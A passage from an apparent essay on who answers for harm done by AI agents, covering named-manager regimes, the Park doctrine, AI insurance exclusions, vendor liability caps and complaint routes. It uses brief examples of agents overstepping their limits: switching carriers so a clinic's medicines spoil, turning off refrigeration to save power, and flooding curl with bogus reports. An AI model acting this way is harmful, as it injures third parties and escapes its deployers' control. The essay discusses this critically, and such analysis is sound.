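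Operators can be traceable without being named publicly. Passers-by can't tell who owns a car from its number plate, but the police can look up the owner. A site that hosts code could similarly keep a verified name for each agent's operator and disclose it only to someone with a credible claim of harm. Some operators would pass their agents off as human, just as some drivers use false plates, but careless operators would be much easier to find.

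### A person with power over the agent

Tracing an agent to a company doesn't identify anyone inside it. Britain's financial regulators deal with this by making firms name people in advance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, even if they did not order the breach or know about it. But the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first passed a version that made managers prove they had taken those steps, but replaced it in 2016.

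The case of the British bank TSB shows how this can apply to a chain of suppliers. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from the main supplier, which relied on subcontractors. In 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly, rather than for the system failure itself.

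Under MAS guidelines, financial institutions in Singapore should identify their senior managers and hold them responsible for the business they run. Like MAS's guidelines on AI, these are not quite binding law. The country's Workplace Safety and Health Act is tougher. If a company commits an offence under the Act, its officers are guilty too, unless they prove that they did not consent to it and took all the care they should have. A director whose company broke the Act by letting an AI-controlled forklift injure a worker could therefore still avoid guilt, but would have to prove their own diligence.

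American law goes further with its responsible corporate officer doctrine. John Park was the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park asked about the problem and heard that a local vice-president was dealing with it, but a later inspection found rodents still there. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park intended the violation or took part in it, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and did not.

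Other executives have received harsher penalties. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella, although the government had found no evidence that they knew about the contamination.

The doctrine applies mainly to offences involving food, drugs and pollution. If an agent turned off the refrigeration in a drug wholesaler's warehouse to save electricity, the wholesaler's president might be guilty without having heard of the agent. But in *Park*, the Court accepted that an officer who was "powerless" to prevent a violation is not guilty. This defence will rarely help an executive who could have limited the agent or refused to use it, but it would often help an overseer who can't change the agent's permissions, so it gives some protection against the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

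None of these rules would identify a person at the freight company who must answer to the clinic. Singapore law requires the company's directors to use reasonable diligence, but they owe that duty to the company rather than to the clinic. The board could still copy the British method by writing down which director approves the agent's limits and giving that director the power to switch the agent off.

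### Insurance and contract caps

Few directors could personally replace S$1,000,000 worth of medicines, and many companies would struggle to do it without insurance. Insurers may already cover a lot of harm from AI because older policies don't mention AI. AIUC, a firm that certifies and insures agents, found in a report that this "silent" cover is concentrated in four common kinds of business policy, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers that never priced this risk have good reason to exclude it once they notice it.

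Many insurers are preparing to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for American liability policies, the broadest of which removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. If the freight company had an American policy with this exclusion, it might have no cover for the spoiled medicines, since its agent runs on a generative model. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state regulatory filings of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, with 2,369 of them in force. The filings don't show how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

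The insurer Berkley has a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. A company that names a director as accountable for its agents should therefore check whether that director's insurance covers claims involving AI, because directors may be unwilling to take the role without that cover.

In March 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report on these gaps, Hill and Pocock, in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, written with MIT and Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the subject. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises what the report found:

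| Type of policy | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Usually no cover for bodily injury, or for financial loss from an AI's false statements |
| Technology errors and omissions | Designed for companies that supply AI, not those that use it |
| Product liability | No cover for purely algorithmic failures that cause financial loss or discrimination |
| General liability | No cover for harm from generative AI if the insurer adopts the new exclusions |

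Deployers can't recover much from their suppliers either. Gallagher Re found that standard contracts cap an AI vendor's liability at 12 months of fees and give no warranty of performance. If the freight company paid S$30,000 a year for its agent, it could recover at most 3 per cent of the clinic's loss from the firm that built the agent. The cap would not normally limit a claim by the clinic against the builder, because the clinic never signed the contract, but the clinic would have to prove that the builder was careless.

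New policies fill some of these gaps. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC publishes a safety standard, has auditors try to make agents fail, and bases its prices on how safe the agent is. The insurers Chaucer and Armilla offer a package that includes a separate policy for losses from the actions of autonomous agents, according to Reinsurance News. Mosaic and Munich Re insure developers against defined performance failures for up to 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that some insurers in London restore cover for AI under specific conditions.

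Insurers could end up doing some of a regulator's work, because a discount for using a list of approved carriers gives companies a good reason to keep one. But insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing S$1,000,000. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and almost never more than 25. If they all rely on the same model and a flaw makes every agent fail at once, average annual claims can be the same, but the insurer would face S$10 billion of claims in a single year, a danger Gallagher Re calls accumulation risk.

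Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The European Commission left this requirement out of the liability directive it proposed two years later. Compulsory insurance would have protected the clinic from a freight company with no money, provided some insurer was willing to sell it. Otherwise, the requirement would amount to a ban.

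British motor insurers also fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate the victims of an agent whose operator never came forward, though they would still have no explanation.

### Complaints from outsiders

Before the clinic can make anyone answer, it needs to know that it has grounds for complaint. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who needs a remedy is often not the person who gave the agent permission, and may never see the agent or its logs. A colleague, for example, may notice only that a record has changed. Only one source in their study clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it discussed contestable AI in general rather than an actual agent.

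Outsiders don't need the full log, which might expose other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo think outsiders may need only a description of the action that affected them, the authority the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. When the agent changed carriers, the freight company could have sent the clinic all this in a short message with a reference number and a telephone number. If the message had arrived before the truck, the clinic could have objected and kept its medicines.

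IMDA recommends a human contact point, which is a start, but the person who answers must be able to stop the agent or correct what it did. Victims also need somewhere to take their complaint if that person refuses. Jake Moffatt could take Air Canada to a tribunal that handles small claims cheaply. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals hear cases without lawyers, for claims up to S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides agree. Shambaugh had no comparable route. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, the site where the agent had submitted its code, to preserve the account as a record. The operator came forward after Shambaugh's story had spread widely, which most victims can't count on.

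Agents can also overwhelm complaint routes. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who reported security faults. Manita and Amari write that the maintainers closed the scheme in February 2026, when reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate. None of the new reports were genuine, whereas more than 15 per cent had been in the past. A company could reduce this problem by prioritising complaints that quote the reference number from its notice, since few unaffected people would have one.

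### Does a named human being answer?

Regulators and courts hold named people accountable for things they did not order or know about, so an agent's autonomy does not prevent someone from being held accountable for what it does. But even the strictest of the rules they apply excuses people who were powerless to prevent the harm, and the others excuse people who took reasonable care.

A company can reasonably name someone to answer for people's decisions about an agent, such as what it may spend, which other agents it may hire and when to switch it off. At the freight company, that person should be the director who approved letting the agent pay without supervision, not the manager who switched it on. The director should have to explain the booking to the clinic, and should face penalties if they ignored an obvious risk. The company and its insurer should pay for the medicines.
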